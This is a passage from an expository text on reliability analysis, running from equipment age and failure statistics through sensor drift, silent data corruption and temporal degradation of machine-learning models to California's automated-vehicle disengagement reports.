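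Some of the difference comes from analysts' decisions. The submarine analysts counted a component as steadily worsening only if its yearly failure rate rose by more than 0.3 percentage points a year and age explained at least a tenth of the variation. Reliabilityweb's *US Navy Analysis of Submarine Maintenance Data*, the last part of Allen's article, explains the 0.3-point cut-off by noting that a 10% failure rate rising at that pace would take 33 years to double.

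The analysts also had to decide when a repaired component counts as new. One device for damping pressure surges had a rubber bladder that began to fail much more often at 133 months. The device followed curve B when they reset its age after both unscheduled repairs and planned overhauls, but curve C when they reset it only after planned overhauls. It followed curve C because some units recorded as old contained fairly new bladders.

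### Age exploration

Before a new airliner model enters service, nobody has seen how its parts hold up at high ages. In *age exploration*, mechanics inspect units at increasing ages and extend the age limits as long as the units remain sound. This lets airlines avoid both keeping cautious limits forever and waiting for parts to fail.

The General Electric CF6-6 engine of the DC-10 airliner started with a limit of 1,500 hours for certain parts. To raise the limit, the FAA required inspections of two sets of parts. At least one set had to be 1,000 to 1,500 hours old, and the other could be as young as 500. United inspected undamaged parts from engines that were already in the workshop after failing for other reasons, so it did not have to take healthy engines apart. These parts are called *opportunity samples*, and new engine types fail often enough to supply plenty of them.

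Two clean samples are weak evidence, however. If a fifth of parts had deteriorated by that age, both samples would still be sound 64% of the time (0.8²). If inspectors also missed half of the deteriorated parts, they would report two clean samples 81% of the time. *Statistical Aspects of the F/A-18 Age Exploration Program* (Lindsay, 1986) examines both the number of samples and the effect of inspection errors for a Navy fighter. The procedure is safest when deterioration is slow and inspections continue after each extension.

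Aircraft structures don't provide opportunity samples, because repairing a major structural part takes the whole aircraft out of service. Airlines instead inspect the aircraft with the most flying hours, so that they find cracks before the rest of the fleet reaches that age. Military services may fly a few early aircraft hard, as *fleet leaders*, to get this information sooner. These aircraft are both the earliest built and the most heavily used, so a crack in one of them could be due to age, an early manufacturing flaw or heavy use.

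The Navy has used age exploration on submarines since the early 1970s, according to NASA (2008). Allen describes a case from the Trident class, whose maintenance plan called for replacing the torpedo tubes' hydraulic cylinders every 160 months. The cylinders' failure rate did not rise with age, and regular pressure tests could catch deterioration early enough, so an engineer removed the scheduled replacement from the plan, avoiding an estimated $2.3 million in costs. Allen cautions that the data can't predict failure rates at ages beyond those studied. The saving is therefore permanent only if older cylinders behave as the younger ones did.

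### The hazard rate, and units that have not failed

Engineers often describe the relation between age and failure with the Weibull distribution. Its *hazard rate*, the failure rate at age t among units that have survived to t, is

h(t) = (β/η)(t/η)^(β−1)

The scale η is the age by which about 63% of units have failed. The shape β determines the direction of the curve. With η = 1,000 hours, the hazard per 1,000 hours would be:

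| β | At 100 hours | At 1,000 hours | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.58 | 0.50 | Risk falls with age |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Age makes no difference |
| 3 | 0.03 | 3.00 | Risk rises with age |

The formula looks like the one for reliability growth in the Crow-AMSAA model, but here t is the age of a single unit up to its first failure, while in that model it is the accumulated test time of a programme whose engineers keep correcting faults.

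A group's failure rate can fall over time (β below 1) because its weakest units fail first, even if no unit improves. If 90 of 100 pumps have a constant 1% chance of failing each month and 10 badly made ones have a constant 20% chance, an average of 2.9% fail in the first month. A year later, most of the badly made pumps have failed, and the monthly rate among the remaining pumps is about 1.2%.

Lifetimes can vary widely even when the hazard rises with age. In a Weibull distribution with β = 2, the hazard is proportional to age, yet the longest-lived 5% of units last more than seven times as long as the shortest-lived 5%. NASA shows the lives of thirty identical ball bearings, run to failure on test machines, and concludes that their variation rules out any effective time-based maintenance schedule, but the variation alone can't establish that. Whether to replace old bearings depends on how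 much the hazard rises and what a failure costs.

To estimate β and η, an analyst also has to use the units that have not failed. Suppose ten bearings start together, three fail at 400, 700 and 900 hours, and seven are still running at 1,000. The failed bearings lasted 667 hours on average, which badly understates how long bearings last. The seven survivors are *censored*, meaning that their lives exceed 1,000 hours by an unknown amount. If the hazard is constant, the correct estimate of the mean life is total running time divided by failures, or (2,000 + 7,000) / 3 = 3,000 hours. In a Weibull fit, each failure contributes h(t)S(t) to the likelihood and each survivor contributes S(t), where S(t) = exp(−(t/η)^β) is the chance of surviving to age t.

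This works only if the reason a unit left observation is unrelated to how close it was to failing. It would not have worked for the Pratt & Whitney JT4 jet engine. About a year after the engine entered service, two of them failed dangerously within three months because of worn turbine blades. Mechanics began to check for loose blades and removed any engine that had them, which prevented all further failures of this kind. An analyst who treated the removed engines as ordinary survivors would conclude that the blades had become safe, when in fact mechanics were removing the engines that were about to fail. A redesign later made the blades safe, and the inspections ended about three years after the two failures.

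Records can be cut off at the beginning, too. The Navy's database held no submarine failures from before 1989. If analysts study 1990 to 2000, the records cover a valve installed in 1980 only from age ten to twenty, so analysts should count it among the units at risk only at those ages. Allen compares the method to reading newspaper obituaries for a few weeks and dividing the deaths at each age by the number of people of that age in the census. The resulting rates show that death is more likely at 80 than at 30, and nobody has to be followed for 80 years to calculate them.

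### Adding temperature, load and site to age

If bearings in a hot plant fail sooner, an analyst who looks only at age will mix the effect of heat with that of wear. The British statistician David Cox proposed a widely used remedy in 1972, the *proportional-hazards model*:

h(t, x) = h₀(t) · exp(γ₁x₁ + γ₂x₂ + …)

The baseline hazard h₀(t) depends only on age and may have the Weibull form or any other. Each x is a condition, such as temperature, load or site, and each γ measures its effect. If γ is 0.0405 per degree Celsius, a bearing that runs 10 degrees hotter has exp(0.405) ≈ 1.5 times the hazard at every age. If a dusty site also doubles the hazard, a bearing at a dusty site that runs 20 degrees hotter than one at a clean site has 1.5 × 1.5 × 2 = 4.5 times the hazard.

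The analyst fits the model one failure at a time. When a bearing fails at 900 hours, the analyst compares it with the other bearings still running at that age. Suppose one hot and three cool bearings were running just before the failure. If heat made no difference, the hot one would have a one in four chance of being the one that failed. With a hazard ratio of 1.5, its chance is 1.5 / (1.5 + 3), or one in three. The analyst chooses the γ that makes the observed series of failures most likely. Because each comparison is between bearings of the same age, h₀(t) cancels out, and the analyst doesn't have to assume its shape beforehand.

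The model assumes that heat multiplies the hazard by the same factor at every age. If heat mostly harms old bearings whose grease has dried out, the single factor will be too high for young bearings and too low for old ones. The analyst can check this by estimating the factor separately for young and old bearings, or can add a term that lets the effect of heat depend on age. A model of the scratched robot lenses would need the same kind of term, because the scratches do harm mainly at night.

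Adding a term to the model doesn't help if the conditions never vary separately, as with the ages of robots that all started work on the same day. An operator needs at least some hot bearings at the clean site or some cool ones at the dusty site, and a record of which they were.

### Age, date and year of manufacture

In any fleet, a machine may fail more often because it has aged, because conditions have changed for all machines, or because it was built in a bad year. These causes are hard to separate because a machine's age equals the current date minus its build date, so any two of these determine the third. Statisticians call this the *age-period-cohort problem*, where "period" means the current date and "cohort" means the units built at the same time.

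Imagine an operator with thousands of pumps, some built in 2020 and the rest in 2021. Yearly failures per 100 pumps are:

| Built in | During 2022 | During 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 12 (age 2) | 15 (age 3) |
| 2021 | 10 (age 1) | 13 (age 2) |

Let a be the number of extra failures for each year of age, p for each later calendar year, and c for each later build year. At least three accounts fit:

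| Account | a | p | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pumps wear out fast, and the newer build is slightly worse | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Pumps wear out more slowly, and conditions are getting worse | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Pumps don't wear at all; conditions are getting much worse, and the newer build is better | 0 | 3 | −2 |

Each account reproduces all four figures exactly. For any number k, adding k to a and c and subtracting it from p leaves every predicted rate unchanged, because the net change is k × (age − date + build date), which is zero. Data from more pumps, years and build dates does not resolve the ambiguity if the effects are linear.

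The choice between these accounts matters when the operator considers an overhaul. If an overhaul made a three-year-old pump as good as new, it would cut yearly failures among the 2020 pumps from 15 per 100 to 6 with a = 3, or to 9 with a = 2. With a = 0, it would not reduce failures.

To choose between the accounts, the operator has to assume something that the table doesn't contain, or collect another kind of data:

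| Comparison | Result | When it gives the effect of age |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 pumps, 2022 against 2023 | 3 more failures in 2023 | If conditions and reporting stayed the same |
| Both builds during 2023 | 2 more among the older pumps | If both builds were equally good |
| Pumps aged two: 2020 build in 2022, 2021 build in 2023 | 1 more in the newer build | Never; it gives the effect of build only if conditions stayed the same |
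| Pumps of one build in one year, with many and few running hours | New data needed | If busy pumps don't also have harsher work, and wear depends on hours |
| New seals in a random half of the 2020 pumps | New data needed | For the seals alone, if fitting them does no damage and they match the originals |

The random replacement involves the least guesswork because both halves share a build year, a calendar year and the same mix of conditions. But Allen found that overhauled submarine components are not always as reliable as new ones. For one type of air dehydrator, past overhauls had brought little improvement. An experiment that used overhauled seals might therefore show no benefit, which would wrongly suggest that seals don't age.

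An analyst can also replace the calendar date with whatever they think changed. If the cooling water got warmer between 2022 and 2023, the analyst can put its temperature into a proportional-hazards model instead of the year. Water temperature varies between sites as well as over time, so the model can estimate its effect. This assumes that nothing else important changed in 2023, including how diligently crews reported failures.

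Abrupt changes in failure rates are easier to trace to a cause than steady ones. If failures jump in 2025 for pumps built in 2020 and in 2026 for pumps built in 2021, both jumps come at age five, and no steady trend in conditions or build quality would produce that pattern. If failures jump in 2025 for both groups, the operator should look for something that happened that year.

The problem also affects how to read United's flat curves. Nowlan and Heap describe an engine that entered service in 1964 and at first failed more often as it aged. Engineers modified the parts responsible, and separate curves for each period showed that the failure rate dropped at the ages compared. If an analyst had pooled all the years, most of the data at low ages would have come from the early, faulty design and most of the data at high ages from the corrected one. The analyst could then have concluded that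 age did not raise the failure rate. The six shares alone don't show how often such improvements hid wear.

### What oil companies and car makers record

Separating wear from operating conditions requires each component's installation date, the dates of any renewals, and the periods during which failures would have been recorded. The age of the submarine or oil platform is not a substitute for these dates, because its parts are replaced over time.

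The oil industry built a shared database for this purpose, OREDA (Offshore and Onshore Reliability Data). According to OREDA's own history, the Norwegian Petroleum Directorate, then Norway's offshore safety regulator, started it in 1981 to collect data on safety equipment. A group of oil companies took it over in 1983 and soon extended it to production equipment generally. Eisinger and Clavé (2018), in *Offshore & onshore reliability data (OREDA®) collection*, report that it had between 7 and 11 member companies over more than 35 years and collected data from the North Sea, Angola, the Caspian and elsewhere.

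One company would struggle to learn much from its own failure records. If a type of subsea valve fails once in 50 years on average, a company that owns 40 sees fewer than one failure a year. Ten such companies together see about eight, but they can pool their records only if they all define "valve" and "failure" the same way.

According to Clavé's *Offshore & onshore REliability DAta (OREDA®)* (2022), OREDA's conventions became the starting point for an international standard, ISO 14224. The standard uses three kinds of record. Equipment records hold the maker, model, start of service, operating time and length of the observation period. Failure records hold the date, what the equipment stopped doing, the physical mechanism, the cause and the effect on production. Maintenance records hold the work that crews did and when they did it. The standard also defines which parts belong to each type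 of equipment, so that companies agree on whether to count a motor failure as a pump failure.

With these fields an analyst can calculate age and exposure, include units that never failed, and compare the same model at different sites. The build date is a less certain guide to time in service, because a pump may spend a year in a warehouse before anyone installs it. A failure rate from the North Sea may not apply in the Caspian, and a new operator that uses the pooled average assumes that its site resembles the mix of sites in the database.

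Competitors needed more than common definitions before they would share failure records, which could embarrass a company or help its rivals, so OREDA made access depend on membership. Members can search the whole database. Their contractors can too, but only for work on the member's behalf and after signing a confidentiality agreement. According to OREDA's list of common questions, associates and paying subscribers see a subset. A company that gives up its access must wait ten years before using the figures it extracted. A not-for-profit company whose members are energy firms now runs the scheme.

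Car makers get failure data from warranty claims. A maker knows when it built each car and when the dealer sold it, and a claim usually adds the mileage and the part replaced. But makers have traditionally known the mileage only of cars that came in for repair, and have had to guess it for the rest, which account for most of the miles driven.

American car warranties often end after three years or 36,000 miles, whichever comes first. The mileage limit can make a constant failure rate appear to fall as cars age. In a hypothetical fleet of 10,000 cars, half are driven 24,000 miles a year and half 10,000, and all average one failure per 100,000 miles at every age. In the first year the cars cover 170 million miles and generate 1,700 claims. The heavily driven cars reach 36,000 miles after 18 months and leave the warranty. In the third year only the other half is still covered, so claims fall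 to 500. An analyst who divided each year's claims by the 10,000 cars sold would see the failure rate drop by about 70%.

Even when cars with expired warranties are excluded, claims fall from 17 per 100 cars in the first year to 10 in the third, because the remaining owners drive less. The maker needs the mileage of cars that never had a claim, which it can get from owner surveys, routine service visits or, in newer models, the car's data connection. Service visits would be the weakest source, since owners who skip them may also drive differently and ignore small faults.

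## Ageing sensors, ageing processors and outdated models, 2012 to 2026

The parts of an AI system can differ in age. A delivery robot might have a camera fitted two years ago, a processor in its fourth year of service and a detector whose training images are eighteen months old. All three ages increase together, as in the age-period-cohort problem, so a worn lens, a failing chip and an outdated model could each produce the same slow increase in errors. These problems require a new lens, a new chip and new training data respectively.

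### Gas sensors

Researchers have studied sensor ageing closely in electronic noses, which identify gases. A metal-oxide gas sensor has a heated layer whose electrical resistance changes on contact with certain gases. Each sensor responds to many gases, so an electronic nose combines several types and uses a classifier, a model trained to identify the gas from the pattern of responses.

A gas sensor can give different readings for the same gas a few months apart, which engineers call *sensor drift*. *Drift in a popular metal oxide sensor dataset reveals limitations* (Dennler, Rastogi and colleagues, 2022) attributes this to the sensor's surface reorganising over time and to gases from earlier measurements staying bound to it, sometimes permanently. The paper also lists humidity, temperature and pressure, although these environmental conditions would affect a new sensor too.

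The best-known record of drift comes from *Chemical gas sensor drift compensation using classifier ensembles* (Vergara, Vembu and colleagues, 2012). The team exposed the same 16 sensors to six gases over 36 months and made 13,910 measurements. According to *Chemical gas sensor array dataset* (Fonollosa, Rodríguez-Luján and Huerta, 2015), a computer passed dry air over the sensors for 50 seconds, then one of the gases for 100 seconds, then clean air for 200 seconds, always at the same flow and heater voltage. This kind of drift is a data pipeline fault because the sensors changed while the gases stayed the same, though researchers also use the data to study concept drift.

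The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Gas Sensor Array Drift Dataset* (2012) sorts its measurements into ten batches by date and reports that classifiers trained and tested within a single batch were 98.9% to 100% accurate in the first nine batches. The sensors could therefore still tell the gases apart after two years. But each gas now produced different readings, and a classifier trained on the early readings became less accurate as the sensors drifted.

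Vergara's team tried to correct this with a weighted ensemble of classifiers trained on data from different periods. The ensemble performed better than the methods they compared it with. But it needs labelled samples from each new period, so somebody has to keep exposing the sensors to known gases.

The batches also differ in their mix of gases, which makes the loss of accuracy harder to measure. Toluene accounts for 74 of the 445 samples in batch 1 but only five of the 1,244 in batch 2. Batches 3 to 5 contain none, and then batch 6 has 467. A classifier that is bad at recognising toluene would seem to improve for a year and then get worse, even if the sensors had not drifted. The length of the collection period, which is needed to calculate drift per month, is also uncertain. The repository lists it as 36 months, between January 2007 and February 2011, but those dates are about 50 months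 apart.

### When the order of recording gives away the answer

A second popular dataset from Vergara's group, published in 2013, has 18,000 recordings of ten gases, made over 16 months with 72 sensors in a wind tunnel. The group mentioned a random order in its description, but Dennler and colleagues checked the times stored in the file names and found that the group had recorded the gases in separate blocks, often weeks apart.

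They then trained a simple classifier on the first tenth of a second of each recording, about 20 seconds before any gas entered the tunnel. It identified the gas correctly 94.3% of the time, compared with about 10% for guessing among the ten gases. It could do this because the sensors' resting values drifted over time, so they indicated roughly when the team had made a recording, and therefore which gas it had used.

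The usual remedy is to subtract each sensor's first reading from all its later ones. This reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance at the start of a recording, but five seconds later, with the gas still off, it was clearly above chance again. The sensors also drifted within each recording, and the drift differed from block to block.

Next, the researchers picked the data least affected by drift: three gases recorded close together in time, without the worst sensor, from a less affected position in the tunnel. Dennler and colleagues reported in their 2021 preprint that, after subtraction, accuracy stayed just above the 33% chance level until the gas was released, then rose to slightly over 60%. Accuracy may have fallen short of 100% partly because sensors at the side of the tunnel probably received less gas. At least 18 publications had used the dataset without guarding against the problem,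 so their accuracy figures are probably too high.

Field data can have the same problem. Suppose the robot company photographed bollards in its first year, when its lenses were new, and rental scooters in its second, when the lenses were scratched. A detector trained on both sets of pictures could learn to associate scratches with scooters. It would then do very well on test pictures from the same collection but badly on the street.

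In the wind tunnel, the sensors' resting values varied most over the 16 months at positions near the centre line, where the gas was most concentrated. Time alone would have affected all positions equally, so exposure to gas probably caused much of the drift. The gas may not have damaged the sensors permanently, because sensors recover slowly after each exposure.

Wörner, Eimler and Pein-Hackelbusch (2025) write in *Long-term drift behavior in metal oxide gas sensor arrays* that only a few drift datasets exist, and that some of them are outdated or lack experimental detail. They published a new dataset covering twelve months of measurements from a commercial electronic nose. It includes temperature and humidity readings, so analysts can check whether an apparent change in the sensors follows changes in either.

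### A fixed target for a camera or a nose

An operator can distinguish a change in the sensor from a change in the world by measuring something that stays the same. For a gas sensor, this means measuring both clean air and a known concentration of a known gas, because the sensor's reading in clean air could hold steady while its response to gas weakened.

For the imaginary delivery robots, the target could be a printed card with fine lines. Every week at the depot, a mechanic photographs it with each robot's camera, from the same distance and under the same lamp. If the lines get blurrier, the camera has probably changed, so the mechanic wipes the lens and takes another picture. If the new picture is sharp, the problem was dirt. If not, it may be scratches or a fault inside the camera. Dirt can build up in one muddy afternoon, so it depends more on the time since the last cleaning than on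 the age of the lens. A lidar, which measures distances by timing reflected laser pulses, also has a window that gets dirty. Its target could be a panel of known brightness at a known distance.

The card may fade, so the depot should keep a second one in a drawer for comparison. Blurry pictures of the card also don't show how many more obstacles the detector misses, so the operator can mount a worn camera and a new one of the same model side by side on a few robots and run the same detector on both recordings. Both cameras film the same streets at the same moments, so the difference in miss rates comes from the cameras.

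### Processors that give wrong answers

Computers have many ways to detect faulty hardware. Memory chips store extra bits that expose errors, and a badly damaged processor usually crashes. But in *silent data corruption*, a chip returns a wrong result without an error signal, and the program keeps using it.

In 2021, engineers at Google and Meta separately reported that some processor cores in their data centres were making calculation errors. One core at Meta returned 0 for the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³, which should be 156, although it calculated 1.1⁵² correctly. A program used the calculation to work out file sizes, so it treated some files as empty and they went missing. Google's engineers estimated that they had a few such cores per several thousand machines.

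Rare faults matter more in AI training, because thousands of chips work on the same calculation for weeks. In 2024 Meta reported on 54 days of training its language model Llama 3 with 16,384 graphics processors. It counted 419 unexpected interruptions and attributed six to silent data corruption. The cluster therefore averaged one such interruption every nine days, or about one per 400 years of use per processor. At that rate, a company with 100 robots, each with one processor, would see about one every four years. The true rate of corruption may be higher, since Meta could count only the cases it noticed.

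The basic check is to repeat the computation, preferably on a different chip, and compare the results. Google's engineers found a core that encrypted data wrongly and then undid its own mistake when decrypting, so the data came back intact. The error showed up only when another core tried to decrypt the data. Operators also run test programs with known answers, either on machines they have taken out of service or in short bursts between normal jobs.

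Repeating everything would double the cost, but there is a cheaper check for matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the work in a neural network. Suppose a chip has multiplied two square matrices A and B to get C. For any list of numbers v,

C·v = A·(B·v)

The operator picks a random v and checks whether the two sides agree. For 4,096-by-4,096 matrices, the original product takes about 69 billion multiplications and the check about 50 million, less than a tenth of a percent as many. Because computers round their results, the two sides may differ slightly even when the product is correct. The operator therefore has to tolerate small differences, so the check can miss a small corruption.

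It is unclear how many of these faults come from age. Google's engineers had some evidence that ageing played a part, as some cores went bad only after long service. But a fault may begin long before anyone discovers it. A core may have left the factory with a defect in a circuit that no program used much until a software update three years later. To show that the chip itself changed, the operator needs a test that the chip passed when new and now fails at the same temperature, voltage and clock speed.

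Errors during training are especially hard to trace afterwards. If a chip corrupts the training calculation, the damage can end up in the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Healthy chips will then reproduce the error exactly, so repeating the model's predictions on other machines won't reveal it.

### Models that get worse without changing

A model's predictions often get worse well within ten years, even though its weights stay the same unless somebody changes or damages the file that stores them. Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) call this "AI aging" in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*.

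They used 32 datasets: the next day's temperature and humidity in Basel, delays at four outpatient facilities, departure delays at 15 American airports, and the next day's closing prices of 11 stocks. They trained four types of model on each: ridge regression (a linear formula), a random forest (an average of many decision trees), gradient boosting (trees added one at a time to correct earlier errors) and a neural network. They left out datasets with abrupt changes, because a model failing after one would be unsurprising.

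They then simulated 20,000 deployments. Each time they picked a random release date, trained the model on the preceding year of data and tested it on data from a random later period. They measured the relative error

E_rel(dT) = MSE(t₀ + dT) / MSE(t₀)

where t₀ is the release date, dT is the model's age and MSE is the mean squared error. A value of 2 means that the squared error has doubled since release.

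The model got worse with age in 91% of the 128 combinations of model and dataset. In some, the error rose gradually, and in others it stayed low for a long time and then rose sharply. Sometimes the typical error hardly changed while the gap between good and bad cases widened, so an operator watching only the average would have noticed nothing. Other models got worse and then better again in a yearly cycle. In one case, a neural network did well for a year and then began to fail, while ridge regression stayed accurate on the same data.

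The 91% is hard to interpret because the paper does not give a threshold for counting a model as degraded. The error measure may also mislead for stocks. If a share rises from $100 to $200 and the model is always off by 2%, its squared error goes from 4 to 16 and E_rel reaches 4, unless the researchers rescaled the prices. More generally, E_rel compares an old model's results on two different test periods, so it will rise if the later period is harder to predict, even if a newly trained model would do no better.

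### Testing models from different years on the same data

In *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*, Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) trained copies of the language model GPT-2 on examples from different years, with equal amounts for each period, and tested them all on the same texts. This avoids the problem of some test periods being harder than others. The eight tasks included guessing a politician's party from a tweet and the number of stars from a restaurant review.

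Their *temporal degradation score* measures how quickly performance falls as training and test data move apart in time. Let S(t′→t) be the performance of a model trained on period t′ and tested on period t. For each training period they calculate

D(t′→t) = −[S(t′→t) − S(t→t)] × sign(t′ − t)

The sign is −1 if the training data are older than the test data and +1 if they are newer. This makes losses negative on one side of the test date and positive on the other, so that a straight line can fit both.

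Suppose the test texts come from 2018:

| Training year | Score on 2018 texts | D |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 70 | −10 |
| 2017 | 76 | −4 |
| 2018 | 80 | 0 |
| 2019 | 77 | +3 |
| 2020 | 72 | +8 |

The best-fitting line through the D values has a slope of 4.3, so performance falls by about 4.3 points for each year of distance. The final score is the average of these slopes over all test periods. It was 7.72 for politicians' tweets and 0.26 for restaurant reviews. The tasks can be ranked only roughly by this score, because the periods varied in length from task to task.

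A fixed test set shows whether newer training data would help, but an operator may also want to know whether the model already in use is getting worse. Agarwal and Nenkova measured both in *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks* (2021), and the answers often differed. In the table below, the tweet-party figures come from Luu and colleagues, and the others are Agarwal and Nenkova's results for the language model RoBERTa. All are F1 scores out of 100.

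| Task | Old model, early test | Old model, late test | Newer model, late test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party of a tweet's author | 91.4 | 48.4 | 78.0 |
| Names in tweets | 67.5 | 77.8 | 80.0 |
| Positive or negative product reviews | 69.9 | 73.9 | 78.9 |
| Subject area of a newspaper article | 84.2 | 78.2 | 86.6 |

The score of the model that predicts politicians' parties from tweets fell 43 points between 2015 and 2020. A model trained on 2020 tweets scored only 78.0 on tweets from that year, so about 13 of the 43 points were probably lost because the 2020 tweets were harder to classify. Training on newer data recovered the other 30.

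The score of the model that finds names in tweets rose by ten points between 2015 and 2019, although nobody had changed the model. Its operator would have seen no reason to worry, even though a newer model would have scored slightly higher. The test material may have become easier. For instance, Twitter raised its length limit in late 2017, and tweets from 2018 were longer and contained more names.

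### Whether model age causes anything

Wear can't explain these results. Luu and colleagues found that models did worse on text both older and newer than their training data. For example, a model trained on tweets from 2020 scored only 45.8 on tweets from 2015. Wear is also an unlikely cause of the yearly cycles in Vela and colleagues' data, because worn parts don't recover with the seasons.

The speed of the decline depends on the subject. In *Mind the Gap*, Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) trained two language models on equal amounts of text and tested both on articles from 2018 and 2019. One model's training data ended in September 2017, while the other's included text from the test years. The model with the older data had 6% to 16% higher *perplexity*, depending on the dataset. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next words a model is choosing between, so lower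 is better. The gap grew with time, and the same model fell behind faster on articles about politics and sport than on those about lifestyle.

Much of the older model's difficulty came from words that had recently become common, such as "Novichok". The first time one of these words appeared in an article, the model's perplexity on it was about 695. The second time, it was 76 if the first appearance was still in the model's context. The weights had not changed, and the model did better because the earlier text supplied information it had lacked.

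Vela and colleagues argue instead that changes in the data may trigger ageing but can't fully explain it, since two models can behave very differently on the same data, and that the remedy lies in the models. They are right that the choice of model matters. Suppose waiting times at a clinic slowly double. A linear formula based on the length of the queue may keep up, but a random forest averages cases it has already seen, so it can never predict a longer wait than the longest in its training data. The forest itself hasn't changed. It loses accuracy because waiting times at the clinic rose and this type of model couldn't follow them.

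Model age therefore mostly measures how much time the world has had to change. Being in use can also make a model perform worse over time, if people change their behaviour in response to it. Agarwal and Nenkova mention spam filters, where the language of spam changes because a filter is in use. In such cases, age should be measured from the model's release, because spammers can't adapt to a filter before it is in use.

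If models aged like bearings, we might be able to calculate their future condition from their past. Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025) tested a similar idea in *Temporal Generalization*. They updated models monthly or yearly, then tried to predict the weights that would suit data from later periods. One method continued the latest change in a straight line, so a weight of 0.30 in January and 0.34 in February would become 0.38 in March. Another averaged past versions, and a third shrank all the current weights slightly.

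None of the methods consistently beat the unmodified latest model. Shrinking the weights helped a little with news text but did poorly on several other datasets. For the straight-line method, the best step size was found using future data, purely as a diagnosis. It was often shorter than the last change in the weights, and sometimes it went backwards. The models were fairly small and the methods simple, so a better method may exist, but it would need some assumption about how the world will change that can't be obtained from past weights.

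Retraining on a fixed schedule, like the airlines' old fixed-hour overhauls, works well only if the world changes at a steady pace. Otherwise the operator retrains too early when little has changed and too late after a sudden change. Retraining can also introduce new faults, for example if the new model can no longer do something the old one could.

### Telling the three apart

Each check holds one part of the system fixed:

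| Suspect | Check | Sign that the suspect is at fault | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Measure the same reference target at intervals | The reading changes although the target has not | The target or the lighting has changed too |
| Processor | Run the same stored input through the same model on several chips | One chip disagrees with the others by more than rounding allows | The fault appears only with certain inputs or when the chip is hot |
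| Model | Train the same recipe on equal amounts of data from different dates and test on the same recent data | The model with newer data does better | Chance differences between training runs, or a change in the sensors |

For the model check, the operator should train several copies for each date with different random starting values, because even copies trained on identical data can differ by a point or two. Luu and colleagues averaged the results of five copies. The operator also needs its old training data and a record of exactly how it trained the original model.

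The order of the checks matters. If the robots' lenses are scratched, recent training pictures will also show the scratches. A detector trained on them may learn to compensate for the damage and outperform the old detector on current video, even if the streets look the same. The operator would then wrongly conclude that the model was outdated, when the scratched lenses were the cause. The same effect appeared with the gas sensors, where newly trained classifiers did well on each batch although the gases had never changed.

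The operator should therefore check the processors and cameras first, then compare the detectors on video from new lenses. The detector trained on scratched pictures could do worse on this video, so its training data should also include pictures from cameras in good condition. If several parts are at fault, a method such as Shapley attribution can divide the loss among them.

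## Disengagement and crash reports from automated vehicles, 2014 to 2026

Checking a lens, a chip or a model requires access to the vehicle and its software, so regulators and outside researchers mostly have to rely on what the company reports. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has collected such reports since 2014, when it began a programme in which companies test automated vehicles on public roads with a person in the driver's seat who can take control. Until the DMV changed its rules in 2026, companies had to report each *disengagement*, meaning each time the vehicle left autonomous mode because its technology had failed or the driver needed to take over for safety.

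### What the disengagement reports contained

Either the car or the driver could start a disengagement. The car might warn that it had lost track of its position, or the driver might decide it was turning too sharply. Each company sent the DMV a report once a year. Before December 2017 it gave only monthly totals, but after that it had to date each event. The reports also gave the location, the car's identification number, a description of the cause, and each car's monthly mileage in autonomous mode, according to *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data from Autonomous Vehicles* (Hong, Min and colleagues, 2021).

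Each company assigned the cause itself, so similar events could be attributed to different causes. If a car braked late for a lorry that cut in, one company might blame the lorry driver and another its own prediction software, and both could be right.

The number of disengagements also depends on when test drivers take over. Suppose two companies use identical software, but one tells its drivers to take over whenever they are in doubt, while the other tells them to wait until the danger is clear. The more cautious company will report more disengagements, although its testing is probably safer. If a car runs a stop sign and the driver doesn't react, the company has no disengagement to report. Pan and colleagues warn that the measure misses hazardous behaviour of this kind.

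Companies also tested in different places. Zoox worked in downtown San Francisco, where a car meets more pedestrians and double-parked vans per mile than it would on a freeway. The reports gave the location of each disengagement but broke down mileage only by car and month, so an analyst could count a company's disengagements on city streets but couldn't calculate the rate per mile there.

### Disengagements per mile at four companies

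Hong, Min and their co-authors analysed the reports of four companies that tested extensively between December 2017 and November 2019. They modelled the rate at which car i disengages on day t as

λᵢ(t) = λ₀(t) · xᵢ(t)

where xᵢ(t) is the distance the car drives that day, in thousands of miles, and λ₀(t) is the disengagement rate per thousand miles, which all the company's cars share. If λ₀ is 0.1 and a car drives 50 miles a day, its expected number of disengagements is 0.005 a day, or one every 200 days. Because λ₀ can change over time, a falling curve means that the company's cars are disengaging less often per mile.

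The researchers fitted three formulas from software reliability engineering and a more flexible curve made of splines, which are short curves joined smoothly. The table's last column shows the rates from the best-fitting formula for each company.

| Company | Cars | Disengagements | Miles | Per 1,000 miles | Fitted rate, start to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 123 | 224 | 2.71 million | 0.083 | About 0.1 to 0.05 |
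| Cruise | 304 | 154 | 1.28 million | 0.120 | About 0.2 to 0.05 |
| Pony AI | 23 | 43 | 0.19 million | 0.225 | About 10 to 0.1 |
| Zoox | 32 | 58 | 0.10 million | 0.593 | About 0.6 throughout |

Pony AI's hundredfold improvement is much less certain than it looks. In the first 200 days, all its disengagements came from two cars that drove about ten miles a day. Even a few disengagements over so few miles produce a very high rate, and two cars are weak evidence about a fleet.

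The researchers also tested whether some cars disengaged more often than others from the same company. They gave each car its own multiplier on the shared rate and estimated how much the multipliers varied. They found almost no variation and concluded that one rate per company was enough. But Waymo had fewer than two disengagements per car and Cruise about one for every two cars, so the test could easily have missed moderate differences, such as those a worn sensor might cause on a few cars.

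### Overdispersion and Waymo's trend

The 2026 analysis by Pan and colleagues used the same 479 events but added them up by company and month. The expected number of disengagements in month t is

E[N(t)] = x(t) · exp(α + βt)

where x(t) is the company's mileage that month, α sets the starting rate and β is the trend. A β of −0.021, the estimate for Waymo, means that the rate per mile falls by about 2.1% a month, or about 40% over two years.

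To judge whether such a trend could be chance, an analyst needs to know how much the monthly counts vary anyway. The basic model assumes a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. *Overdispersion* means that the counts vary more than this. Pan and colleagues measured it with

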